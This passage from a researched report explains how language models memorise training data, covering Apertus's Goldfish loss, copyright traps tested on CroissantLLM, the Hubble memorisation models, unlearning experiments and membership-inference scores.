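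The team compared the output with the real continuation using Rouge-L. This score is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, divided by the length of the original. If the original is "the cat sat on the mat" and the output is "the dog sat on a mat", the shared sequence is "the sat on mat", which scores 4/6, or 0.67, counting words as tokens. A perfect copy scores 1. Unrelated passages from Gutenberg books score about 0.18, because any two English texts share many common words.

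Across all combinations of repeats and prefix length, average scores ranged from 0.166 to 0.188 for the 8B model and from 0.167 to 0.194 for the 70B model. The 70B model's highest score came from passages inserted 128 times, with the longest prefix, but passages it had never seen scored 0.186 at the same prefix length.

A low score can also mean that the model was repeating itself. A model that always picks the most probable token may repeat the same few phrases, which don't match the real text. This happened with Apertus, where only 22% to 31% of the tokens in the 70B model's continuations were distinct, against 54% in the real text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore repeated the test with nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most likely ones that together make up 90% of the probability. The share of distinct tokens rose to about 50%, but Rouge-L stayed between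 0.175 and 0.180, so the repetition had not been hiding widespread word-for-word recall.

The looping output does contain one trace of the repeats. Continuations of passages inserted 128 times had about 44 more distinct tokens in 500 than continuations of unseen passages, so the model had evidently kept something from the repeated passages.

Rouge-L can miss much of what a model has stored, because it measures only the text the model produces. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion weights using the ordinary loss, but put 4,000 tokens of unrelated text in front of each repeated passage. Rouge-L was 0.176 for passages that occurred once and 0.181 for those that occurred 128 times. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, fell from 82 to 3.6 over the same range. The model had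 therefore stored a great deal about the repeated passages without reproducing them. Apertus's weights and the inserted passages are public, so outsiders can calculate its perplexity too.

A determined attacker would also try stronger methods than sampling text. Hans and colleagues tested beam search, which follows many possible continuations at once (30 in their test) and keeps the most probable. A mask that left out a third of the tokens resisted this attack, but lighter masks resisted it less, and Apertus's is far lighter. Membership inference also still worked, with one test identifying over 60% of the repeated articles at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, whichever mask they used. Unlike differential privacy, which a later section covers, masking offers no guarantee against extraction.

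### What the ordinary loss would have done

The cleanest test would be to train a second Apertus on the same data with the ordinary loss. Without that comparison, the flat scores don't show how much the Goldfish loss contributed. The nearest substitute is a set of smaller models that Xu and colleagues trained with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, once with each loss, on 83 billion tokens, 2% of them from Gutenberg books. The table gives Rouge-L scores from Hernández-Cano and colleagues for 500-token continuations after a 50-token prefix, with Apertus added for comparison.

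| Model | Loss | 1 repeat | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Ordinary | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.525 | 0.751 |
| 1B | Goldfish | 0.168 | 0.174 | 0.196 | 0.260 | 0.290 |
| 3B | Ordinary | 0.171 | 0.200 | 0.497 | 0.756 | 0.890 |
| 3B | Goldfish | 0.171 | 0.185 | 0.260 | 0.296 | 0.306 |
| 8B | Ordinary | 0.172 | 0.275 | 0.637 | 0.878 | 0.967 |
| 8B | Goldfish | 0.172 | 0.226 | 0.298 | 0.314 | 0.321 |
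| Apertus 8B | Goldfish | 0.167 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.167 | 0.173 |
| Apertus 70B | Goldfish | 0.167 | 0.169 | 0.174 | 0.169 | 0.170 |

At 128 repeats, the 8B model trained with the ordinary loss reproduced the passages almost perfectly, scoring 0.967, while the 8B model trained with the Goldfish loss scored 0.321. The 8B Goldfish model also did better than the ordinary-loss model on 10 of 11 benchmark measures, though the results at 1B and 3B were mixed.

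But 0.321 is still well above the baseline, and Apertus 8B, with the same masking rate and a similar size, scored 0.173. Something besides the mask must have helped. The lengths of the matching runs also suggest this. If Apertus had memorised every token it trained on, it would typically continue a passage correctly for about 50 tokens before reaching the first masked token. In the 70B model's continuations of passages inserted 128 times, the longest exact match averaged six or seven tokens, compared with five for unseen passages.

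The most likely explanation is dilution. Apertus was trained on about 180 times as much text as the small models, and *Hubble* (2025), discussed in a later section, finds that memorisation depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the training data. Training also continued for another 3 trillion tokens after the last inserted passage, which may have weakened what the model had memorised. Apertus also differs from the small models in its design and training settings.

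Xu and colleagues, by contrast, guess that an unprotected 70B model might memorise a passage after only two or three repeats. They extrapolate from experiments in which word-for-word recall became substantial at about 64 repeats for the 1B model, 32 for the 3B and 16 for the 8B. The estimate rests on three models trained on 83 billion tokens, and dilution would probably raise the number of repeats needed a good deal for a model trained on 15 trillion. The small models are good evidence that the Goldfish loss reduces recitation, but how much Apertus would have recited without it is unknown.

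It is also unclear how the timing of the passages affected recall. Among the 5% that the models recalled best, passages inserted in the first 9 trillion tokens were recalled more strongly than those inserted between 9 and 12 trillion. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suggest that models may retain early texts better, but warn that the two sets of passages may differ in difficulty. Another possible explanation is that the 70B model was trained on the later passages far less often than planned. Those passages belonged to a collection of about 9.3 trillion tokens, and the model was trained on only about 3.4 trillion tokens from it before the team moved on, so it would have had far fewer repetitions unless the team compensated for this.

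### Famous texts that got through

Of the 10,672 Gutenberg passages tested, 22 scored 0.7 or more. All came from canonical works, including Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. The team treats high scores on tables, recipe lists and contents pages separately, because a model can continue those by following the pattern.

The 22 passages also appear across the web in slightly different forms, and the hash fails on near-duplicates. One extra token changes the product for every window that contains it, so the gaps can move for about the next 50 tokens, until the windows match again. The inserted Gutenberg text has a line break about every 21.5 tokens, so almost every window contains at least two. A web page that breaks its lines elsewhere can therefore have different gaps throughout. A space at the start of a line can have the same effect, because it may change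 how the software splits the next word into tokens.

The model then trains on the tokens masked in one copy when it processes the other. For a 500-token passage with two unrelated masks, there is about an 82% chance that no token is masked in both copies. In that case, training on the two copies covers the whole text, much as it would with random masks.

Only 0.2% of the passages failed, but that rate is a poor guide to the risk for copyrighted books. Most of the inserted passages came from books that few websites copy, and the team inserted identical copies, which the hash handles best. Models are most likely to memorise popular protected texts, such as song lyrics, bestsellers and syndicated news, which people copy across the web with small changes. The next section covers how strongly models memorise near-duplicates in general.

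Hans and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem and advised developers to standardise the text before hashing it, for example by removing soft hyphens and unusual spaces. Apertus's algorithm hashes the tokens as they are. Ignoring line breaks and spacing would probably have prevented some of the failures, though not those where the wording differs. To test the weakness directly, the team also planted random token sequences in the pretraining data that recur with different text in front of them, which changes the hash.

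### What the data filters remove

A model cannot memorise a text that is missing from its training data. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but most training collections follow only the requests that were in place when a page was crawled. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles crawled in 2015 would stay in the collection. The Apertus team applied the requests retroactively. For the million English and million non-English web domains that supplied the most text, it fetched the robots.txt files as of January 2025 and looked for blocks on AI crawlers from 11 organisations. If a site blocked any of these crawlers, the team removed its pages from every crawl since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

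The filter misses sites outside those two million domains and opt-out requests made after January 2025. Where the team found no robots.txt file, it treated the text as usable, so the owner of a site that had already shut down could not opt out. A more basic limit is that robots.txt applies to a website rather than to a copyrighted work, so a novelist can block crawlers from their own site but not from someone else's page with a chapter pasted into it. The Goldfish loss also handles these near-duplicates badly.

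For post-training, the team dropped datasets whose licences did not clearly allow redistribution and commercial use. In a trial on a partly trained 8B model, Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this filter lowered the average of 13 benchmark scores from 0.466 to 0.435, almost entirely because of worse results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

To protect people's privacy, the team searched the pretraining text for email addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers, which have fixed formats that software can recognise, and replaced each with a neutral marker. They did not search for names, home addresses, phone numbers or descriptions of someone's illness. They also skipped the mathematics and code data, where the search too often flagged harmless strings. The Goldfish loss does little to make up for these omissions, because personal details are short. A phone number of 12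 tokens has a 78% chance of containing no gap, in which case the model trains on every digit.

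## Marking documents so their use can be detected: CroissantLLM

Opt-outs such as robots.txt protect authors only if developers respect them, which outsiders can rarely check. A privacy group at Imperial College London tested another option, in which authors mark their texts before publishing and later look for traces of the marks in new models. The team building CroissantLLM, a French-English model, agreed to include marked texts in the model's training data for the test.

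### Two teams and one training run

CroissantLLM is a small model with 1.3 billion weights. Faysse, Fernandes and colleagues (*CroissantLLM*, 2024) trained it on 3 trillion tokens, with equal amounts of French and English plus some code. The core team came from the French engineering school CentraleSupélec, the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon and three companies, Illuin Technology, Unbabel and Equall. Training took 17 days on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the French government.

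The Imperial group collected out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg and inserted the marks. The CroissantLLM team added the marked books to the training data, where they made up less than 0.04% of the tokens the model processed. The Imperial group then analysed the finished model. Outsiders can repeat the analysis because the CroissantLLM team released the weights, dozens of intermediate versions and the training data, and the Imperial group released its code.

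Manuel Faysse coordinated the CroissantLLM project and also co-wrote the Imperial paper on memorisation, though he and his colleagues call the researchers who did that study an independent team.

### How a copyright trap works

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps, so that a rival who copied the map would copy the street too. Nobody can look up a fictitious street in a language model's weights, so an author has to look for a statistical trace instead. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, adapted the idea as follows:

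1. The author generates a set of made-up sequences and picks one at random as the trap.
2. The author repeats the trap many times in the document and keeps the other sequences unpublished, as controls.
3. When a new model comes out, the author compares its loss on the trap with its loss on the controls.

An unusually low loss on the trap suggests that the developer trained the model on the document. This evidence is stronger than ordinary membership inference because the trap is chosen at random from a set of sequences. If the model never processed the document, the trap has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss in a set of 1,000. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) therefore treats random marks placed before publication as a sound way to limit false positives. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*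 (2024) proposes a similar test.

### The experiment

The Imperial group used Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, to generate traps of 25, 50 or 100 tokens. It sorted them into ten bands by perplexity, a measure of how poorly Llama 2 predicts the text. A trap in the lowest band reads like an ordinary blog post about taking up exercise, while one in the highest begins "Founded over seventieth FAR FAR and then over the year".

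The group inserted one trap into each book, at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 random places. They used 50 traps for every combination of length, surprise and number of repeats, which took 6,000 books. In another 1,500 books, they repeated an excerpt from the book itself 100 times. CroissantLLM trained on every book twice, so a trap with 1,000 copies appeared 2,000 times in its training.

The controls came from the same generator as the traps and had the same mix of lengths and predictability, but the group left them out of the training data. Because each trap's location and number of repetitions were random, the group could attribute differences in detection to the insertions. Hubble's developers later inserted many more kinds of text in this way.

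The group tried three tests. One used CroissantLLM's loss on the sequence, and another used only the 20% of tokens that the model rated least likely. The best test divided CroissantLLM's loss by that of a reference model, Llama 2, on the same sequence. The table gives its AUC, based on 500 traps and 500 controls in each condition.

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
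| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

With samples of this size, chance alone would put 95% of scores between about 0.46 and 0.54, so most conditions failed. The 25-token traps were nearly undetectable even with 1,000 copies, and the 50-token traps failed with 100. The 100-token traps scored 0.550 with a single copy, but ten copies did no better, which may mean that the traps and controls differed slightly by accident. The signal was clear only for 100-token traps with 100 or 1,000 copies and 50-token traps with 1,000 copies. The other two tests never scored above 0.611.

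The group also tested 50-token excerpts from the books themselves, repeated 100 times, and these scored only 0.492. The failure of the traps at 100 copies therefore can't be explained by their being unrelated to the surrounding text, which might have led training to treat them as noise. The group did not try excerpts with 1,000 copies.

More surprising traps were easier to detect. Among the 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the least surprising to about 0.8 for the most surprising. This is inconvenient for authors, because readers would also find the most detectable traps the strangest. Context also made some of the shorter traps easier to detect. When the group gave the model the 100 tokens of the book that preceded a 50-token trap, the AUC at 1,000 copies rose from 0.627 to 0.685.

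Without traps, the books were practically undetectable. Two existing methods for recognising whole documents scored 0.513 and 0.524 on unmarked books, although they had scored 0.86 and 0.88 on other models. Meeus and colleagues attribute the drop to CroissantLLM's small size and large training set. The earlier scores may also have been too high, because in such tests the documents that were in the training data often differ in other ways from those that were not.

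### Deduplication

Developers often remove repeated text before training, and traps rely on repetition. Removing duplicate documents does not harm a trap whose copies are all in one book. But some developers also delete any run of 50 or more tokens that occurs elsewhere in the data, which would include a 100-token trap.

Meeus and colleagues replied in 2024 that this finer deduplication takes a lot of computation and can make models worse, so traps would remain useful for the foreseeable future. Three of the four, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, later abandoned that defence. In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Nature Communications, 2026), they accept that common deduplication methods would easily remove exact traps.

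Their alternative is to make every copy slightly different. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) had already tested this in *Mosaic Memory* by training CroissantLLM further on 100 books, each containing ten versions of a 100-token trap. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90, and replacing four tokens in all but one of them lowered it only to 0.87. Replacing 32 tokens lowered it to 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy. Four evenly spaced replacements kept the longest run shared by two versions below 50 tokens on average.

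Ten copies were enough here because the group trained the model on a small collection at a learning rate that left clear traces. An author whose text goes into a pretraining corpus would need far more copies.

### How much a near-duplicate counts

The Nature Communications paper measures how much a near-duplicate adds to memorisation compared with an exact copy. Shilov and colleagues call this the exact duplicate equivalent, written ρ (rho), and calculate it in three steps:

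1. They insert a sequence and nine altered versions of it into the training data, train a model further, and record the AUC for detecting the original sequence.
2. They repeat the training with 1, 2, 3 and up to 10 exact copies, and find the number of copies, ν, that would give the same AUC.
3. They calculate ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1), subtracting 1 from each number because one of the ten versions is always the original.

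A ρ of 1 means a near-duplicate counts as much as an exact copy, and 0 means it adds nothing. In one run with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, the ten versions had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36 / 9, or about 0.60. The table gives averages over five runs for GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open-weight model.

| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
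| ρ | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Small models from Google, Microsoft and Meta gave similar results. The group calls the effect mosaic memory, because the model pieces a sequence together from overlapping fragments. Inserting a random token after every 20 tokens interfered surprisingly little, with ρ still at 0.83.

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Paraphrases written by three language models had a ρ between 0.13 and 0.34. Replacing 15 tokens at random gave a higher ρ of 0.43, even though it badly garbles the meaning. The models trained in the study had at most 2.7 billion weights, and the group trained them further rather than from scratch, so larger models trained from scratch might retain more of the meaning.

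These results make the Goldfish loss's weakness more serious, because the near-duplicates that shift its gaps also reinforce each other. Such near-duplicates are common. Shilov and colleagues searched part of SlimPajama, a public training collection whose makers had already removed duplicate documents, and estimate that a sequence with 1,000 exact copies also has about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 token edits. Many come from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which differ little beyond the name and a few facts. Deleting repeated runs of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits.

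The findings also weaken a conclusion that Faysse and colleagues drew from the trap experiment. The experiment did not change the model, but they cited it as a reason to release CroissantLLM without fear of leaking private data, because only "artificially extreme cases of data repetition" had left a trace. SlimPajama, which supplied nearly all of the model's English text, contains more than 700,000 sequences with at least 1,000 exact copies. An average over 500 traps could also hide a few that the model memorised well. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a short text with few copies is unlikely to leave a detectable trace in a model this small.

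### Whether authors could use traps

A novelist could not insert a thousand copies of a 100-token trap without roughly doubling the length of the book. The copies would come to 100,000 tokens, and the average book in the experiment had 98,000. If the copies were varied to survive deduplication, the novelist would need about 1,280 of them, each with five tokens replaced, assuming that a ρ of 0.78 still held at that scale.

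A news site could instead put one copy of the trap on each of a thousand pages and hide it from readers. Meeus and colleagues hid a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that Apache Nutch, the crawling software behind the web archive Common Crawl, collected it. But anyone who copies only the visible text of an article leaves the trap behind, and a developer could then train on that copy without the trap revealing it. Publishers also cannot mark pages that crawlers have already collected.

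It is also uncertain how many traps would survive a developer's filters. The group found that common filters, including those that remove high-perplexity text, did not affect its traps. However, the CroissantLLM team had agreed to include the marked books, so the experiment did not test the traps against a developer trying to remove them. Such a developer could discard invisible text or pay for a more thorough search for near-duplicates. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their method makes evasion easier.

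The membership test needs token probabilities, so it cannot be used on most commercial chatbots. Text output is a poor substitute. Shilov and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo with the first half of sequences it had trained on ten times. The membership test detected these sequences with an AUC of 0.964, but the model's continuations had an average similarity to the real text of only 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1. For sequences it had trained on once, the similarity was 0.12.

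Even with token probabilities, one trap is weak evidence. The group did not report true-positive rates at low false-positive rates for the CroissantLLM traps. If the scores of traps and controls followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.748 would mean detecting only about 8% of traps at a false-positive rate of 1%. Under the same assumption, averaging the scores of 20 different traps would typically give a result that occurs by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Using 20 traps would take 20,000 insertions, which a large web publisher could manage. Traps therefore look practical mainly for such publishers, and only against open-weight models whose developers make little effort to remove the traps.

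Newer proposals try to make the marks less conspicuous or harder to remove. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) plants invented facts, such as the country of origin of a dish called Heritage Pie, and compares the model's loss on them with its loss on 1,000 control facts. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 even after full paraphrasing of the marked text. That would be a considerable advance, but paraphrases had a low ρ in the Imperial experiments, which is a reason to test the method on a model pretrained at full scale.

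## Building models to study memorisation: Hubble

The trap experiment depended on another team agreeing to add marked books to its training data. In October 2025, researchers at the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany released Hubble, a set of fully open models they had trained to study memorisation. Three of the researchers, Johnny Wei, Ryan Wang and Robin Jia, had earlier proposed a test much like copyright traps.

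The Hubble researchers trained their own models because it is rarely possible to tell whether a finished model memorised a sentence through repetition or would have predicted it easily anyway. Simple sentences tend to recur, so counting copies on the web does not distinguish between the two. Other researchers had avoided this problem by training small models on artificial text, but those models are very different from commercial ones. Hubble uses ordinary web text and a slightly modified version of Meta's Llama 3 design.

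### Twin models and inserted texts

The main set has eight models in four pairs. Each model has 1 or 8 billion weights and was trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The *standard* model in each pair was trained only on filtered web text. The *perturbed* model was trained on the same text in nearly the same order, with extra passages inserted between documents.

The team randomly assigned each passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. As with the copyright traps, random assignment lets the team attribute differences in memorisation to the number of copies. To keep the counts accurate, the team first removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the passages. The insertions totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger, and did not make the models worse at general tasks.

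| Risk | Inserted text |
|---|---|
| Copyright | Passages of 1,000 characters from popular and little-read Gutenberg books, and from recent Wikipedia articles in place of news; one sentence from each of many pairs with the same meaning |
| Privacy | Invented biographies; the openings of European Court of Human Rights cases; chats under random usernames |
| Contaminated tests | Questions with answers from seven benchmarks, which can make a model look more able than it is |

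The paired sentences reflect a distinction in copyright law, which generally protects the wording of a fact but not the fact itself. If a model assigns a higher probability to the version it trained on, it has retained the wording. The 8B and 1B models began to do this when the training data contained about four copies of a sentence.

The team also trained three 1B models with one group of texts each. These models behaved like the one trained with all three groups, so the groups barely interfered with one another.

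### Copies and model size

Random assignment also makes Hubble a good benchmark for membership inference. An earlier benchmark, WikiMIA, used older Wikipedia articles as members and newer ones as non-members, so a method could score well by detecting dates. In Hubble, the two groups differ only by chance. The table gives the AUC of the simplest method, which uses only the loss, for the models trained on 500 billion tokens.

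| Text | Model | 1 copy | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-read books | 1B | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| Little-read books | 8B | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Invented biographies | 1B | 0.506 | 0.557 | 0.696 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| Invented biographies | 8B | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MMLU questions | 1B | 0.499 | 0.524 | 0.575 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
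| MMLU questions | 8B | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The 8B model needed about a quarter as many copies as the 1B model to reach a similar score. On book passages, the 8B model scored 0.732 at 16 copies, and the 1B model scored 0.730 at 64.

Single copies were practically undetectable. The standard 8B model, which had never trained on the single-copy book passages, scored 0.522 on them, and its perturbed twin scored only 0.539. The best of the four tests, a refined version of the one that uses only the least likely tokens, reached between 0.545 and 0.580 on single copies. However, none of the four used the standard twin as a reference model, which would have made the test much stronger. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), covered in the next section, made a comparison of that kind and reached 0.767 on documents that a model had trained on once.

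Whether a text counts as memorised also depends on the measure. For Wikipedia passages in the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, loss was clearly lower at four copies, but word-for-word recitation became noticeable only at 16.

For some benchmarks, one copy of a question in the training data was enough to raise a model's score on it. The models had mostly learned the answers rather than the skill. WinoGrande's questions come in pairs, where a small change of wording reverses the answer. Models trained on one question of a pair did worse on the other than on questions they had never seen.

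### Diluting sensitive text

*Hubble*'s main finding is that models memorise a text less when the same number of copies appears in a larger training corpus, an effect the team calls dilution. The 8B models trained on 100 and 500 billion tokens processed the same inserted texts equally often. On nearly every test, memorisation rose more slowly in the 500-billion-token model as the number of copies increased.

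This supports the explanation that dilution helped limit memorisation in Apertus. Its 128 copies in 15 trillion tokens were about as frequent as four copies in Hubble's larger corpus, and at four copies Hubble's 8B model scored only 0.556 on book passages.

The team goes further and concludes that a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus determines the risk. Two corpus sizes, with one model for each combination, are not enough to establish an exact rule. CroissantLLM is about as large as Hubble's 1B models and trained on some traps about 670 times per trillion tokens, with an AUC of 0.748. Hubble's 1B model scored 0.999 on passages it trained on 512 times per trillion. Frequency alone therefore does not predict the result, though the passages were roughly twice as long as the traps, which may explain much of the gap.

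Research on data poisoning also gives developers some reason not to assume that a rare text in a huge corpus has no effect. Souly and colleagues (2025), whom the Hubble team cites, found that poisoning a model takes a near-constant number of planted samples, even as the training corpus grows. However, reacting to a planted trigger is a different task from recalling somebody's address.

Dilution is also a little odd as advice, because developers already train on about as much text as they can afford, and few would pay for five times as much to protect a few passages. The finding is more useful for judging how much a model is likely to have memorised than for deciding how to train one.

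### Placing sensitive text early

The second recommendation comes from six more 1B models, each trained on 100 billion tokens, with the texts inserted only during one half or one quarter of training. The model that saw the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training. Checks every 2,000 steps showed memorisation rising as the copies came in, then fading. When the insertions fell in the last quarter, the model memorised more than one trained with the copies spread over the whole run.

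Hubble's timing runs count against the Apertus team's suggestion that models may retain early texts better, because they inserted the same collection of texts at different points in training. Later papers are consistent with Hubble's finding. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* also found that older memorised text fades as training continues. To test unlearning, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) used artificial noise that another team had added while training a model with 2.7 billion weights. It used noise from the last tenth of training because recent insertions leave the strongest trace.

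A developer who can identify sensitive text could delete it instead of placing it early in training. Early placement makes sense mainly for text that the developer wants to use but not reproduce, such as licensed books. Using such text early may conflict with the common practice of ending training on selected, high-quality text.

Placing text early in training also offers little protection if the developer publishes intermediate versions of the model, as the Hubble and CroissantLLM teams did. Anyone can then download the version in which memorisation of that text was strongest.

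### Larger models and the cost of testing them

It is unclear how far either recommendation applies to the largest models. The team tested timing only on 1B models, and Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble models. Developers usually enlarge the model and the corpus together, and a larger model strengthens memorisation while a larger corpus weakens it. Hubble has too few sizes to show which effect is larger.

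Small models are also an imperfect guide to which texts a large one will memorise. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* tried to forecast this for the Pythia models from training runs that used less compute, and found that a large model's early checkpoints were more useful than smaller, fully trained models.

Computing time is the main obstacle to a direct test. Training a 1B model on 100 billion tokens took 1,130 GPU hours, and an 8B model took 7,620, or about five days on 64 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. At that rate, each 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens would have needed about 38,000 GPU hours. The whole project used about 200,000, equivalent to 130 days on 64 GPUs. The researchers got the computing time through a US pilot programme that gives academics access to computing, with support from NVIDIA.

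That is about a fiftieth of what the Swiss AI Initiative used in its first phase. If computation grows with the number of weights times the number of tokens, training one model on the scale of Apertus 70B takes about 260 times as much computation as Hubble's largest run, and training a pair takes twice that. A well-supported university group can therefore run controlled experiments at Hubble's scale, but not at the scale of the models most people use.

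### Recovering details from the biographies

Each invented biography follows a fixed template and gives a person's name, nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a long ID number. The team tried to recover one detail at a time. The easiest prompts supplied every other detail, and the hardest supplied only the name. The model either chose from 10 candidates (15 for email addresses) or wrote the answer itself.

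When the prompt gave the most context, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens chose correctly almost every time with just 16 copies in its training data. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. Few attackers know everything about a person except one fact, so the near-perfect figure overstates the everyday risk. However, the team tried only simple prompts and regards its results as a lower bound.

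The details also differed a great deal in how easily they came out:

- The team could recover email addresses with every kind of prompt. The 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the right one 86% of the time for the most repeated biographies, even though the wrong options looked very similar.
- Given the name and nationality, the models picked the right occupation less than half the time, while they could pick most other details almost perfectly at high copy counts.
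- The models could write out the ID number after the rest of the biography, but not after the name alone, when they produced a generic sentence instead.
- Most other details became harder to recover from a short prompt the later they came in the biography.

The standard models, which had never trained on the biographies, could often guess a nationality from a name, so some correct answers were not leaks.

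The team used the chats to test whether a model reveals things that nobody stated directly. They gave the model a description of a person, such as a dancer who dislikes country music, and asked it to choose from 10 usernames. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens chose correctly up to 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies in its training data, compared with 10% by chance. When asked to match a username to a description, it did little better than guessing.

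### People whose details recur across the web

Dilution offers much less protection to people whose details appear on many websites. Hubble's team kept the number of copies fixed while the corpus grew fivefold, but a developer who enlarges a corpus by collecting more of the web will probably also collect more pages about those people, so the relative frequency of their details may hardly fall.

Those pages would also differ in wording. To test the effect of this, the Hubble team had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite every copy of each biography, keeping the facts, and trained two more models on the results. Given the most context, the 8B model trained on the rewritten copies picked the right detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. But given only the name, it did better than that model when there were many copies. Varied wording seems to teach a model the facts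 in a form it can use in new contexts.

The Imperial group had found that paraphrases add little to a model's memory of a particular wording. That is reassuring for a novelist, but a model can reveal someone's home address in any wording. Deleting exact duplicates would leave the paraphrases in place, and the Goldfish loss would skip different tokens in each one, so a model could still learn the address from them.

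Removing exact copies of a text may not prevent a model from reciting it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Weren't Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted texts from the training data and showed that models could still complete them word for word. Near-duplicates also complicate detection. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) notes that a membership test may flag a record because the model trained on its near-duplicates, so a flag does not show that the exact record was in the data.

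### Trying to remove text after training

Unlearning means removing particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It matters for privacy because EU law gives people a right to have their personal data erased.

The team tested three unlearning methods on the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens. It tried to remove half of the book passages and biographies that had 256 copies in the training data while keeping the rest. Ideally, the model would treat the removed texts as the matching standard model does and otherwise stay the same. Two of the methods, RMU and Representation Rerouting, disrupt the model's internal activity on the target text. The third, SatImp, trains the model to assign the text a lower probability, with more weight on some tokens than others.

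None of the three methods reached the target. All of them weakened the model's memory of the texts it was meant to forget, but they also damaged its performance on the half it was supposed to keep and on similar texts it had never trained on. SatImp came closest. Using the kept half directly as the material to preserve did not solve the problem, and RMU and Representation Rerouting did worse.

A developer who wants a model to forget all its memorised biographies might accept this, but it is a serious failure for one who must honour a single person's request without affecting what the model knows about others. Texts with 256 copies are also a hard case, and texts with fewer copies might be easier to remove.

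Older benchmarks are less demanding in some ways. TOFU and MUSE use text added through fine-tuning, whereas Hubble's texts were included in pretraining in a known number of copies. WMDP tests the removal of hazardous knowledge rather than particular texts. Several later projects have still used the older benchmarks or built their own. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports improvements on all six of MUSE's measures, and *LACUNA* (2026) trains personal details into existing OLMo models to create a new test.

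Hubble's intermediate versions would also suit a newer method, presented in April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise 'Undo Button' for AI Memory*, the method uses saved versions of a model to work out how particular data changed it, then reverses the change. Hubble has 52 saved versions of each main model trained on 100 billion tokens and 243 of each trained on 500 billion. The standard twins show what the model would have been like without the inserted texts.

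Researchers would still need sensitive tests to tell whether such a method had worked. *REMIND* (2025) measures how a model's loss changes when its input changes slightly, and found traces of supposedly removed text that the usual tests had missed.

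## Detecting whether a document was used in training: the OLMo 2 experiment

Hubble's developers knew how often they had inserted each text. Someone who suspects a company of training on their work usually has only the finished model, and has to infer from its behaviour whether the work was used. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced this problem to machine learning with a medical example. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a certain disease. Anyone who already has a patient's record and can show that the model was trained on it learns that the patient has the disease.

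Their method used "shadow" models, which imitate the target but train on data the attacker chose. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, they can train another model to distinguish the shadow model's outputs on those records from its outputs on new ones. The attacker then applies this model to the target's outputs to predict whether a record was in the target's training data. Shokri and colleagues tested this on classifiers built from 10,000 shopping records with Google's and Amazon's online services, and reached median accuracies of 94% and 74% respectively.

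Language models are harder to attack because few attackers can afford to train imitations of them, and because a model may process a given text only once in pretraining. Most later work therefore uses scores that require only the probabilities the target model assigns to each token.

### Scoring a text

The simplest score is the average log-probability of the text's tokens, which is minus the loss:

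loss score = (1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A higher score suggests a member, but any predictable text also scores well. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed Min-K%, which averages only the K% of tokens that the model rated least likely:

Min-K% = (1/E) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the E least likely tokens

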